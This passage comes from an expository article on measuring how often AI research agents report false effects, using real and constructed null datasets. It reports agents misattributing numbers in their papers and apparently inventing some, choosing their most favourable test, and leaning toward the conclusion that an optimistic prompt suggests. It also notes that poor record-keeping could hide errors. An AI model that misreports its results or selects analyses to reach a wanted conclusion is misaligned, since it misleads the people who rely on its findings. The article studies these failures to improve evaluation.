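Few fields have 234 settled null results, so an evaluator who needs that many will have to construct data without an effect.

Differences between agents need a margin of error too. With 60 controls of each kind, the standard error of the difference in balanced accuracy between the permissive and strict agents is about 5 percentage points, if their errors are independent. A 2.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. Their false positive rates differ by 25 points, with a standard error of about 7, so a test of this size would almost certainly detect that difference.

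### Repeated runs and related questions

Running an agent three times on each of 20 negative controls gives 60 results but doesn't meet the requirement for 59 controls. If one dataset contains a misleading pattern, the agent may mistake it for a real effect in all three runs.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variation in results into differences between questions and differences between runs on the same question. The share due to differences between questions is the intraclass correlation, *ρ*. With *n* questions and *k* runs of each, the results are worth about

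*nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. In Liu's experiment, run-to-run differences accounted for 26% of the variation in verdicts for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46% for GPT-6.1 Terra, so *ρ* was 0.74 and 0.54. At those values, three runs on each of 20 questions are worth about 24 and 29 questions respectively. Even an unlimited number of runs would be worth only 27 and 37.

Evaluators can allow for this by resampling at two levels. They draw questions at random with replacement, draw runs within each chosen question, recalculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times to get an interval. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) does this for engineering tasks. It also reports an interval of 0.305 to 0.326 on its scoring scale, calculated by resampling only the runs and keeping the same 26 tasks. That interval is narrow because it covers performance on those tasks only, not how the agent would do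 on others. For settled questions, the evaluator should resample positive and negative controls separately and keep questions that share a dataset together.

Shared technical settings can also make results on different cases correlated. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared agents with themselves, using different random seeds, so that every difference was noise. The variance of the success rate was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce when one seed controlled a whole run, and 0.9 times when each case had its own seed. An evaluator can run the same check before trusting a reported difference between two agents.

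Repeated runs are more useful for comparing versions of an agent on the same questions than for estimating error rates. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), only 39% of the variation in single-run scores, pooled over three tasks, reflected real differences between configurations. At that level, it takes about seven runs of each configuration to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common standard. To estimate error rates, it is better to add new questions and repeat only a subset to measure consistency. The score for a repeated question should be the average over its runs, not a majority vote, unless users will also run the agent several times and take a vote.

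### Direction and size of the effect

If an agent reports a real effect in the wrong direction, the evaluator should list the answer separately and not count it as a detection, because a user who acted on it would do the opposite of what the evidence supports. An agent can make this error by misreading how a variable is coded, for example by taking 1 to mean "untreated" when it means "treated". On a negative control, a reported effect in either direction is a false positive.

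To score effect sizes, the evaluator needs the agent to give an estimate and a confidence interval for every question, whatever its verdict. Scoring only the reported effects makes even a sound method seem to exaggerate, because overestimates are more likely to be significant. If the true effect is twice its standard error, an unbiased analysis finds it significant about half the time, and those significant estimates are nearly 40% too large on average. If the true effect is four times its standard error, the minimum suggested earlier for a positive control, the exaggeration is about 1%.

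The evaluator can measure bias by averaging the differences between the agent's estimates and the answer key. The evaluator can also check what share of the agent's 95% intervals contain the true value, as drug-safety researchers did for their methods. When the key gives only an estimate of the true value, correct 95% intervals will miss that estimate more than 5% of the time, so the evaluator has to allow for error in both the agent's estimate and the key's.

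### Stated probabilities

An agent can also give the probability that an effect exists. This is usually graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the effect is real and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the effect is real and 0.81 if it is not, while an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. On average, an agent scores best by stating the probability it actually holds, which is why Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the reward when training language models to express uncertainty.

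A fair comparison requires the agent to know roughly what share of the tested effects are real. When the strict agent reports an effect, the probability that it is real is 90% if half of the tested effects are real, but 50% if only a tenth are. An agent that assumes real effects are rare will look too cautious on a test where half the effects are real. The evaluator can state the share in the instructions, or use the AUC to score only whether the agent gives real effects higher probabilities than absent ones.

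The probabilities may also add little to the verdict. Liu asked agents how likely their forecasting model was to beat a simple benchmark on later data. In all 3,990 runs of the commercial agents in the main experiments, the agent answered that its model would win if and only if it gave a probability of at least 50%. Knowing the probability as well as the verdict improved the Brier score by no more than 0.005. Those probabilities concerned one model's performance, so agents might do better on the simpler question of whether an effect exists. An evaluator should check this before using the probabilities to rank findings.

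### Written conclusions

Research reports usually make several claims, and a single verdict ignores most of them. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, a test based on published machine-learning findings, grade the whole conclusion. A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into separate claims, then checks which ones match. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that the key supports, and recall is the share of the key's claims that the agent found. Their harmonic mean is the F₁ score:

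F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the key contains four claims and the agent makes six, three of which each match a different claim in the key. Precision is then 50%, recall is 75% and F₁ is 60%.

The other three claims count as false even if they are true, because a published paper rarely reports everything its data could show. Wang and colleagues found that, of the claims that had counted against four agents, between 4.5% and 10.9% were plausible alternatives. Most of the rest contradicted the paper or were irrelevant. This suggests that the problem is small for those agents, but it could grow as more capable agents find more that the original authors missed. The evaluator can put unmatched claims in a separate category and have experts review a sample of them without knowing which agent made each claim.

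The automated grader also makes mistakes. When people checked a third of the reference cases in FIRE-Bench, the grader had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86. This is accurate enough to compare agents whose scores are far apart, but not agents whose scores differ by a few points.

For a negative control, the answer key must include the absence of the effect as a claim. Otherwise the agent's correct conclusion matches no claim in the key and lowers its precision. An agent can also raise its claim-level precision by adding obvious claims that are in the key. It is therefore best to score the main verdict first and use the claim-level results to see what else the agent got right or wrong.

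*TruthInsightBench* (2026) uses a language model to grade the evidence for each claim instead of checking claims against an answer key. The 29 grading items include whether the agent used controls and tested other explanations, and a well-supported null result can earn as much credit as a positive finding. New claims can therefore be graded fairly, but a carefully documented claim can still be wrong, and tests on settled questions can show how often that happens.

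### Checking the test with trivial strategies and a reference

Before testing any agent, the evaluator should check that strategies requiring no research fail and that a sound analysis passes. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) sets out rules for this. In its six tasks, an agent orders batches of experiments from a simulated laboratory, which mostly replays published measurements, and then delivers a model that predicts new results. To pass, the agent must both find enough good designs, such as effective catalysts, and rank unseen designs well enough.

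They set the pass marks by four rules:

- A reference solution, which a competent scientist could have written, passes both parts with a margin of at least 10%.
- Strategies that ignore the experimental results, and models that use no new measurements, fail on at least 90% of the different ways of dividing the data.
- The agent never has to find more than half of the good designs available.
- The hidden test data contain enough good designs for the ranking score to work.

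An agent that does nothing must also score zero. These checks exposed several shortcuts. In a task on proteins that detect lead, counting certain mutations ranked the later designs well without any experiments, so Wen and Liu removed those designs. In a task on magnetic alloys, a fixed rule would have met a pass mark of 50%, so they raised it to 60%.

The reference is less reliable on the task about oxygen-producing catalysts, where it passed for only six of 12 orderings of the catalogue, including the released one. The order determined which of the equally good first experiments it chose, so a capable agent could fail this task through bad luck.

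The same approach works for settled questions. Suppose the pass marks are a false positive rate of at most 10% and a detection rate of at least 70%:

| Strategy | False positive rate | Detection rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "effect" | 100% | 100% | Fail |
| Always answer "no effect" or "cannot tell" | 0% | 0% | Fail |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | Fail |
| Run 20 independent tests and report any with p < 0.05 | 64% | At least 98% | Fail |
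| Run one suitable test planned in advance | 5% | About 98% | Pass |

The reference in the last row assumes unbiased data and effects at least four times their standard error. With 60 negative controls, it would still exceed the 10% limit by chance about 3% of the time. For questions with confounding, the evaluator needs a reference that adjusts for it correctly, and should remove or rewrite any question that the reference cannot answer. The evaluator also needs a baseline model that is given the question but not the data, to show how many answers an agent could guess or remember.

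### Checking that the numbers come from real runs

A correct verdict deserves credit only if the agent's work supports it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers that agents had written for the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, which includes all the files from each run. They checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 211 were results, and 53 of those results lacked support. In 47 of the 53 cases, the number appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjustment for the sampling method, such misattributed numbers made up about 81% of the unsupported ones.

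Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or a baseline result as the new method's. One gave a value of 1.57 for the extra operations a quantum circuit needed, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. Only six numbers were missing from the files altogether. The agent may have invented them, or calculated them without saving the results.

Checking whether a number appears somewhere in the files is almost useless, because this check accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files, then repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered values. It certifies the number only if the words and labels match well enough and the original value matches better than all ten altered ones.

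Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 had the right source (92%, with a 95% interval of 84 to 97%). But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also sound, so a failed check is a reason to look more closely, not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence accepted far more of the sound numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were sound.

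These figures come from one benchmark and a fairly small sample, and tracing a number to a run doesn't show that the experiment was well designed. Tracing is easier in a test on settled questions because the evaluator needs to trace only the estimate behind each verdict. The evaluator can require a final script from the agent, run it in a clean environment, and compare the output with the report. When agents order experiments, the evaluator can follow Wen and Liu, whose laboratory software keeps a record the agents cannot change.

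If an agent's estimate cannot be reproduced or traced to a run, a correct verdict should earn no credit, but a false positive should still count as an error. Otherwise the agent could lower its false positive rate by keeping poor records.

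## Data built to contain no effect, and what agents report on them

Few fields have enough settled null results for a precise test. An evaluator can make up the number with constructed nulls, datasets that contain no effect because somebody built them that way. They cost almost nothing to produce, and if the construction works, the right answer is certain. There are four usual methods:

| Method | What it keeps | How it can go wrong |
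|---|---|---|
| Simulate data without the effect | Only what the evaluator programs in | The program creates a pattern by accident |
| Shuffle the link between cause and outcome in real data | Each variable's own distribution, and any links left alone | A weak shuffle leaves some of the effect, and a strong one makes the data absurd |
| Assign a made-up treatment at random in real records | Real outcomes and all the links between other variables | The standard analysis may have more than 5% false positives even without a search |
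| Compare two runs of one identical system | Real variation between runs | A hidden setting makes the runs differ systematically |

### Simulated data

Liu simulated monthly stock returns with the equation

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *μ* + *βx*ₜ + *ε*ₜ₊₁

where *r* is the return, *μ* its average, *x* a predictor and *ε* random noise. Setting *β* to zero gives a null. Other values of *β* give positive controls that look just like the nulls, so an agent can tell them apart only by analyzing them.

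The noise in data built to contain no effect can itself be predictable. To make the returns more realistic, Liu first drew the noise in blocks from a limited pool of values based on real market data, so the same sequences kept recurring. Some of the agents' models looked for earlier matches to the latest returns and forecast whatever had followed them. This also worked on the held-out months, which contained the same sequences. An agent that reported predictability in such data was right, although the answer key listed the data as unpredictable. Liu based the main error rates on other samples, with freshly generated, normally distributed noise.

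Rounding can also create an effect. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) simulated survey answers in which the effects of different characteristics added up, with no interaction between them, and then rounded the answers to a four- or five-point scale. Suppose the usual answer is 3.0 and each of two characteristics adds 0.4. Either one alone gives 3.4, which rounds to 3, but together they give 3.8, which rounds to 4, so the rounded data contain an interaction. In an average dataset, about 3 of 738 combinations departed noticeably from simple addition, and the paper's test gave false positives in more than 5% of datasets built this way. Evaluators should therefore check that the effect is absent from the final file the agent will receive.

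### Shuffled data

The crudest shuffle reorders every column of a real dataset independently, which removes every link between variables, including those any reader would expect. A row might then describe a five-year-old with a doctorate, and an agent that notices could answer "no effect" without analyzing the data. Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled 11 datasets this way, and they list as a next step null datasets that keep a realistic structure among the other variables. Shuffling only the column for the supposed cause preserves the links among the other variables, such as age, income and the outcome.

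Some data must be shuffled in a way that keeps related values together. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared AI models' scores on benchmark questions. For each question, it randomly reassigned the scores among the models, but kept together the two scores that a model had earned under two testing procedures. This preserved each question's difficulty but removed any true difference between models. In 200 shuffles of each of four benchmarks, the paper's method found at least one false difference between models in 5.0 to 7.0% of shuffles. These rates are consistent with the intended 5%, given standard errors of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

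With time series, an evaluator can try to remove an effect by shifting one series relative to another, which keeps the trends and cycles within each, but the shift has to be long enough. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) shifted quarterly records of companies' actions. On the real data, its test had an AUC of 0.658, where 0.5 is guessing. A shift of one quarter left the AUC between 0.627 and 0.675, so almost all of the effect remained. The AUC fell to between 0.480 and 0.507 only at shifts of five to eight quarters, and at fifteen it was back up to 0.554. Evaluators can find remaining effects like these by running a conventional test on the shifted data before any agent sees it.

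### Made-up treatments and identical systems

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, built randomised experiments out of real databases, including Amazon book reviews and Formula 1 results. They assigned each customer, product or driver to "treatment" or "control" by a coin toss. For a positive control they added a known amount to the treated group's outcomes, and for a null they added nothing. The outcomes and the variables that predict them are real. The coin toss guarantees that nothing confounds the comparison, which makes this null easier to recognise than one in most observational data.

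Even so, a 95% confidence interval from an analysis chosen before seeing any results excluded zero in 7.5% of these nulls. An evaluator who expected 5% would have blamed an agent for the extra 2.5 percentage points. A fair evaluation compares the agent with a fixed reference analysis on the same data.

The fourth method compares a system with itself. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* ran the same undefended agents repeatedly against the same attacks, with different random seeds. For one agent, Llama-3.1-8B, the share of successful attacks varied by up to 5 percentage points between runs, which is as large as many effects researchers would like to report. Adding a real defence to this agent seemed to lower the success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another.

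To test a research agent that runs machine-learning experiments, the evaluator can supply two "methods" that have different names but do the same computation. Any improvement the agent reports of one over the other is then a false positive. The code for the two methods should look different enough that a quick comparison of the files doesn't show they are equivalent.

These pairs are not valid nulls when the runs differ in something that affects the result. In the security benchmark, the seed determined the order in which an agent saw its tools. Sorting the tools in alphabetical rather than reverse alphabetical order raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate by 18.8 points.

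The same runs can also provide positive controls. The researchers made a random set of attacks fail in every run of one group, which planted a defence of known strength. With six runs per group, a randomisation test detected a planted effect of 3 points in all 2,000 trials. A standard test on one run per group detected it in 29.5% of trials.

### What an agent reported on shuffled data

Rewolinski and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on each of their 11 shuffled datasets. The average answer for each dataset was between 7 and 32 on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"), so on average the agent got all 11 right.

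Some single runs still gave a strong "yes". In these, the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or relied on its most favourable test. Averages don't show how common such answers are. On a dataset about children copying the majority, the answers averaged 32 with a standard deviation of 20. If they were roughly normally distributed, nearly one in five would be above 50 and count as a false positive.

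Having another copy of the agent review each analysis did not help much. The reviewer estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, these estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the other runs' actual results, compared with 0.34 on the real data.

Rewolinski and colleagues also built data in which the predictors explained 1% of the variation in the outcome, for users who consider an effect that small worthless. In two datasets, on red cards in football and on mortgage approvals, the average answer moved to the "yes" side. The agent was not wrong, because the data did contain an effect. The task therefore has to state the smallest effect that counts, as it does when the data contain a real null.

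### Four agents on simulated stock returns

Liu's experiment measures false positive rates directly. Liu gave each agent 700 months of simulated returns and eight unnamed candidate predictors, rescaled to make them harder to recognise. The agent had no internet access and could run code or try a specification up to 40 times in total. It was asked to build a model that would forecast returns better than their historical average. It then had to choose one of three answers: the model would beat the average over the following months, it would not, or there was nothing to find.

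In 110 samples, none of the predictors had any relationship with later returns. Thirty of these samples included a slow-moving predictor whose random changes were correlated with those of the returns, which can make an ordinary regression show a relationship that isn't there. For comparison, Liu ran a regression test on each predictor and on the average return of the past year, correcting for the nine tests.

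| | False positive rate (95% interval) | Detection rate, strongest effect | Detection compared with an equally permissive test, new simulations | The same, on the agents' own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% (25 to 43) | 74% | −10 points (−21 to 2) | +6 (−6 to 14) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% (11 to 24) | 57% | −10 (−23 to 8) | −1 (−15 to 12) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% (35 to 53) | 84% | −3 (−13 to 7) | +11 (−2 to 24) |
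| Qwen3-32B | 35% (27 to 45) | 44% | −42 (−53 to −29) | −26 (−45 to −10) |
| Corrected regression test | 8% | 56% | | |

All four agents reported success on nulls more often than the regression test did. Terra seems the best at detection, but it also had the most false positives. Once Liu matched the false positive rates, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better or worse than the test. Qwen3-32B, an older open-weight model, was clearly worse. It reported success on 40% of the nulls built most like the positive controls and on 44% of the positive controls themselves, so its verdict was almost no help in telling them apart.

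The instructions did not set a significance level, so an agent with a rate of 34% broke no rule. The rate shows how little evidence the agent needed to report success. The agents were also predicting whether a particular model would win, which is slightly different from whether an effect exists, and they did this poorly too. When Opus, Sol and Terra predicted a win, the model beat the average over the next 360 months in 41%, 48% and 35% of cases, while the mean probabilities they gave were 59%, 69% and 66%.

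Relying on these verdicts would have lost some of the available gain. A forecaster could use the agent's model when the agent predicts it will win, and the historical average otherwise. On the samples with the strongest effect, forecasts based on the commercial agents' verdicts explained 0.16 to 0.17% more of the variation in returns than the historical average did, while forecasts based on the regression test explained 0.23% more.

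### One sentence about significance

Liu then added a sentence to the instructions, telling the agent to predict a win only if it would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for every specification it had tried. The sentence did not specify a test.

| | False positives without the rule | With the rule | Detection without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
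| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The figures for Sol and Terra without the rule come from new runs. On the nulls, 100 verdicts changed from a win to something else, and none changed to a win.

The rule looks worthwhile for Opus. If a tenth of the tested effects were real, Opus's false discovery rate would fall from about 80% to under 40%, and it would still find 45% of the real effects. A regression test about as strict as Opus under the rule detects 39%. Sol and Terra became far more cautious than necessary. They found 6% and 15% of the effects, while a test with a false positive rate of 1% still detects about 25%.

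An evaluator who looked only at false positives would have ranked Sol first. It is still uncertain whether the rule keeps the false positive rate at 5%, because the 95% interval for Opus runs from 1 to 8%.

A researcher could instead take the decision away from the agent. Liu applied a standard forecasting test to the agents' models on the 360 months of data the agents had not seen. The test gave no more than 5% false positives, but it detected only 25 to 28% of the strongest effects for the commercial agents. It also requires the held-out data to be independent of the rest, which was not true of the samples with recurring sequences.

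### Prior opinions and repeated runs

On those earlier samples, Liu also tested adding a sentence to the instructions that said either that prior research pointed to a genuine signal or that predicting returns was very unlikely to work. Opus predicted a win in 32% of samples with the sceptical sentence, 46% with neither and 61% with the optimistic one. The corresponding figures were 19%, 38% and 59% for Sol, and 34%, 68% and 87% for Terra.

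The 160 samples included real effects as well as nulls, so these are not false positive rates. But the optimistic sentence also raised the share of positive verdicts on the nulls alone. The recurring sequences explain only part of the change. When Liu recounted Terra's results on the least favourable assumption about every run that had exploited those sequences, the gap between the two sentences fell from 53 to 42 points. Using real data, Miao and colleagues found that longer statements of opinion had a similar influence.

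The verdicts also varied between identical runs. Liu ran each agent three times on 20 of the nulls, and all three verdicts agreed on 80% for Opus, 85% for Sol and 70% for Terra, but only 45% for Qwen3-32B. A single run on a null can therefore produce a false positive that the next run would not repeat.

Results from four agents with one set of tools and one budget cannot establish a general error rate for research agents. Any real predictor had a linear effect, which suits the regression test and gives an agent little credit for more inventive analysis. Liu tried the 5% rule on only three agents and only with the strongest effect, so it is unknown how the rule would work with weaker effects.

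### Searching on the data that supply the evidence

He and colleagues looked at a narrower source of false positives. In a randomised experiment, an analyst can make the estimate more precise by adjusting for things that predict the outcome, such as a customer's past purchases. Any reasonable adjustment gives an unbiased answer if the analyst chooses it beforehand, but choosing one after seeing which gives the most interesting answer can produce a false positive.

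Eleven language models each analyzed 240 experiments with no effect, 60 from each of four databases. Each model had ten rounds to find a good adjustment and saw the estimate and p-value after every round. At the end, it had to tell a product team whether the effect was significant. The reported 95% interval excluded zero in 11.1% of experiments across all models (95% interval 10.0 to 12.4%), with rates for individual models ranging from 9.6 to 12.5%.

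In the other condition, the data arrived in ten batches. The model had to fix its adjustment for each batch before seeing that batch's outcomes, and could then use those outcomes to improve the next adjustment. He and colleagues call this Lock Before Reveal. The false-positive rate was 5.4 to 7.9%, or 6.8% pooled, about the same as the 7.5% with no search. When they ran all the adjustments from this condition on the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rate rose again, to between 8.8 and 12.1%. The extra false positives came from choosing among the results, not from the models proposing worse adjustments when they could see everything.

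He and colleagues describe this as a doubling, which is true relative to the expected 5%, but it is an increase of about half over the 7.5% they measured without a search.

The rates are well below Liu's, probably for two reasons. An analyst has much less room to find a misleading pattern in randomly assigned data than in 700 months of returns with eight predictors. He and colleagues also applied a fixed rule, counting the intervals that excluded zero, while Liu's agents decided for themselves how much evidence was enough.

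Adding batches to a test helps diagnose why an agent reports false positives. If its false positive rate is high on complete data but normal when it has to commit in advance, the problem is selection. If the rate is high in both conditions, the cause is something else, such as how the agent calculates standard errors. Using batches also wastes less data than holding some back. In experiments with a real effect, He and colleagues' full system gave intervals 17 to 19% narrower than those from searching on three batches and then estimating from the other seven.

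### POPPER and e-values

POPPER, the falsification system mentioned earlier, tries to limit false positives while an agent runs several tests of one hypothesis. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how it works:

1. A language model receives the hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (an immune signal). It sees the names and descriptions of the available data, but not the values. It proposes a sub-hypothesis that the data can test, for example that ZAP70's activity rises and falls with that of related genes.
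2. A second model scores how closely the sub-hypothesis follows from the main one. If the score is too low, POPPER discards the proposal.
3. An agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value, *p*, into an e-value, *e* = *κp*^(*κ*−1), where *κ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
5. It multiplies all the e-values so far. If the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the accepted false positive rate, POPPER declares the hypothesis supported. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a limit of three or five.

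An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect. The formula in step 4 has this property because its average over all p-values from 0 to 1 is 1. If each e-value averages at most 1 regardless of earlier results, their product also averages at most 1, so it can reach 10 no more than 10% of the time. POPPER can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 10 and still have a false positive rate of at most 10%. With ordinary p-values, checking after every test and stopping at the first significant result would raise that rate.

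In the ZAP70 example, the first test gave p = 1.0 and an e-value of 0.5, which implies that *κ* is 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, or an e-value of 5.33, for a product of 2.67. The third test failed to run. The fourth gave p = 0.00047, an e-value of about 23, and the published product is 30.78. The three p-values alone would give about 61, so POPPER seems to have counted the failed test as p = 1. Both products are above 10. The option to stop at any time makes the requirement stricter for a single test, which needs p = 0.0025 to reach 10 by itself, instead of p = 0.10.

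The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- If the main hypothesis is false, there is no effect in any of the sub-hypotheses either.
- Each p-value is valid given everything seen before, so nobody may choose a test by looking at the data it will use.
- The decision to stop depends only on results already in hand.

The third assumption is easy to meet. The relevance check is meant to enforce the first, but when people rated 90 proposals, they accepted 77% as strongly implied, compared with 85% for the model. The second is doubtful because, although the model that designs the test sees no data values, the agent that runs it inspects and cleans the data before choosing a suitable statistical test, and the assumption rules out that kind of freedom.

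Measurements on null data are therefore more informative than the proof. Huang and colleagues made nulls by shuffling columns and set *α* at 10%. The broader of their two benchmarks, DiscoveryBench, covers six fields and has 86 real findings and 86 nulls. The interleukin-2 benchmark has 20 findings and 50 nulls.

| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | Detection, DiscoveryBench | Detection, interleukin-2 |
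|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 64% | 58% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61% | 90% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74% | 80% |
| A coding agent without these safeguards | 7.8% | 0% | 38% | 1% |

On a third benchmark, about another immune signal, POPPER had a false positive rate of 8.5% and detected 59% of real effects. Its false positive rate was close to the target on every benchmark, although one rate, 10.3%, was slightly above the target and the paper's text describes it as below. The coding agent made few false positives mainly because it rarely reported anything.

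The 34% without the relevance check points to a risk in using shuffled data. Shuffling a column leaves its average and spread unchanged, so a test of whether that average differs from some fixed number can still be significant on data meant to contain no effect, even though the test has nothing to do with the hypothesis. Evaluators should check which statements their shuffle has made false.

The statistics also could not compensate for a weak model. The results in the table used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate rose to 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 benchmark. With OpenAI's o1, the rates were 9% and 3%. Current models are much stronger than any of these and may make fewer of the mistakes that Huang and colleagues found most often, which were misread p-values (36% of failures) and ineffective tests (28%).

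### Hypotheses that agents propose

In all these experiments, the evaluator supplied the question, but an agent working on open problems often chooses its own. Bao and colleagues found that, when choosing questions, models propose nulls even less often than human authors, who did so in 0.8% of papers. The gap remained when the models could read the paper's introduction and when the articles were published in 2026. Research systems that could search the web also rarely proposed a null.

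Bao and colleagues considered two reasons why models might avoid proposing null results. One is the shortage of null results in the training data, and the other is that models are trained to please people. However, models without that training to please did not consistently propose more null results.

Models also seldom reject an idea. Models that Bao and colleagues asked to rate hypotheses put nearly all of them in the upper middle of the scale, while experts gave weak ones low marks. An agent that screens its own ideas this way will discard few bad ones, so a larger share of the effects it tests for will not exist, and its false discovery rate will rise.

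### Whether constructed nulls can replace real ones

Unlike real nulls, constructed ones have answers that don't depend on someone's choice of margin or on studies that might later fail, and researchers can make as many as they need. But most constructed nulls lack confounding. Shuffling or randomising a treatment removes its links with everything else, including age, illness and income, which make real observational nulls hard. An agent that never adjusts for anything could do well on hundreds of shuffled files and then wrongly report from real data that acid-reducing drugs cause bleeding.

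An evaluator can put some of the confounding back by shuffling within groups. Suppose a file has 10,000 younger and 10,000 older patients. A drug goes to 20% of the younger and 60% of the older, and 1% of the younger and 4% of the older have a bleed. The evaluator shuffles the drug column separately within each age group. The drug now has no effect among patients of the same age, but users are still older:

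| | Patients | Expected bleeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,000 | 20 + 240 = 260 | 3.25% |
| Non-users | 12,000 | 80 + 160 = 240 | 2.00% |

The raw data show a relative risk of about 1.6, more than five standard errors from no effect. An agent that adjusts for age will find no effect. If the evaluator deletes the age column, no analysis can remove the false association, so the best answer is "cannot tell".

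This null is much more demanding than a plain shuffle, and the answer is still certain. But it contains only the confounding the evaluator thought of and had a column for. Real records are also affected by confounders nobody recorded, errors that affect one group more than another, and patients who drop out for reasons related to the outcome. The synthetic positive controls in drug safety have the same limitation.

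Tests on real data also show agents making the opposite mistake, rejecting sound data. *DISCERN* (2026) tests agents on public datasets with confounders and misleading tools. Agents got full marks in 60.8% of evaluations where they had to judge whether the data were sound, and in 34.2% of those where they had to verify an analysis. They lost some of those marks for rejecting sound data. The false positive rate on constructed nulls doesn't measure this mistake, because an agent that distrusts every file would score perfectly.

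An evaluation should include both constructed and real nulls and report the results separately. A few hundred constructed nulls, many of them shuffled within groups, can measure the false positive rate to within a few percentage points. Even 20 real nulls can then show whether that rate is far too low for real data. If an agent's false positive rate is 3% on the constructed nulls and stays the same on real ones, it should report about 0.6 false positives in 20, and four or more would be very unlikely. An agent that reports six has either encountered a kind of confounding that the constructed data lack or found mistakes in the answer key, and the evaluator can read those six analyses to find out which.

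## How instructions and analytic freedom move the verdict

An agent's error rates depend on its instructions. In Liu's experiment, adding one sentence about significance or earlier research changed them. An evaluator who tests a single wording learns the error rates for that wording only. To judge how much the wording matters, the evaluator first needs to know how much verdicts vary when the wording stays the same.

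### Identical instructions

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code international survey data and had them test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. 73 teams of human researchers had already tested this hypothesis on the same data. Each agent did the whole task 20 times, from a written plan to a written conclusion, with no memory of earlier runs. In two of its runs, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, and Codex did so in three. Someone who ran either agent only once would probably have seen "no support", but could have seen the opposite.

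Replacing one agent with another can change the analysis even if the prompt stays the same. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 specifications per run (range 14 to 107), while Codex averaged 18 (range 2 to 58). Claude Code's main model usually included both the share of immigrants already in a country (the stock) and the rate at which people were arriving (the flow). Codex usually tested the two separately, as did all the human teams in the comparison sample.

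Gao and Xiao's 150 agents also worked from the same data, hypotheses and instructions. Ciprian, in *150 Claude Code Agents Got the Same Data. They Produced Different Results*, stresses that the agents' results differed because they made different reasonable choices, not because they made errors.

Some of this freedom comes from gaps in the instructions. Alizadeh and colleagues also asked both agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and social policy. With the original code, the agents matched every coefficient except one that was misprinted in the published table. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%, but they almost never matched the exact numbers. Some details were missing from the study, such as the fact that an income of 999,996 in one survey meant "no answer".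 An evaluator should settle such clerical details in the task description and leave open only the choices that require judgement.

### Opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues gave agents opposite opinions and asked them about four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. On each question, twenty agents held one opinion and twenty held the opposite.

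On immigration, the estimates from the two sides differed by an average of 0.020, meaning they disagreed by 2 percentage points about how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one point. Among 42 human teams with known views on immigration, the gap was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. The agents' results also looked far more certain, with z-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) that differed by 5.7 between the two sides, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

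The team then shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any link with attitudes to welfare. The gap fell to 0.008 but did not disappear. The file covers about 152,000 people, but immigration varies only between those 107 combinations, so an agent can find plenty of chance patterns. The gap is a difference between average estimates, not a false positive rate.

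Each agent worked in ten rounds of ten specifications. In the logs, the two sides' first-round results were nearly the same. The gap between them then widened as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, which Miao and colleagues call exploration. It grew again when each agent picked one of its 100 specifications as its main finding, which they call selection. Both stages contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

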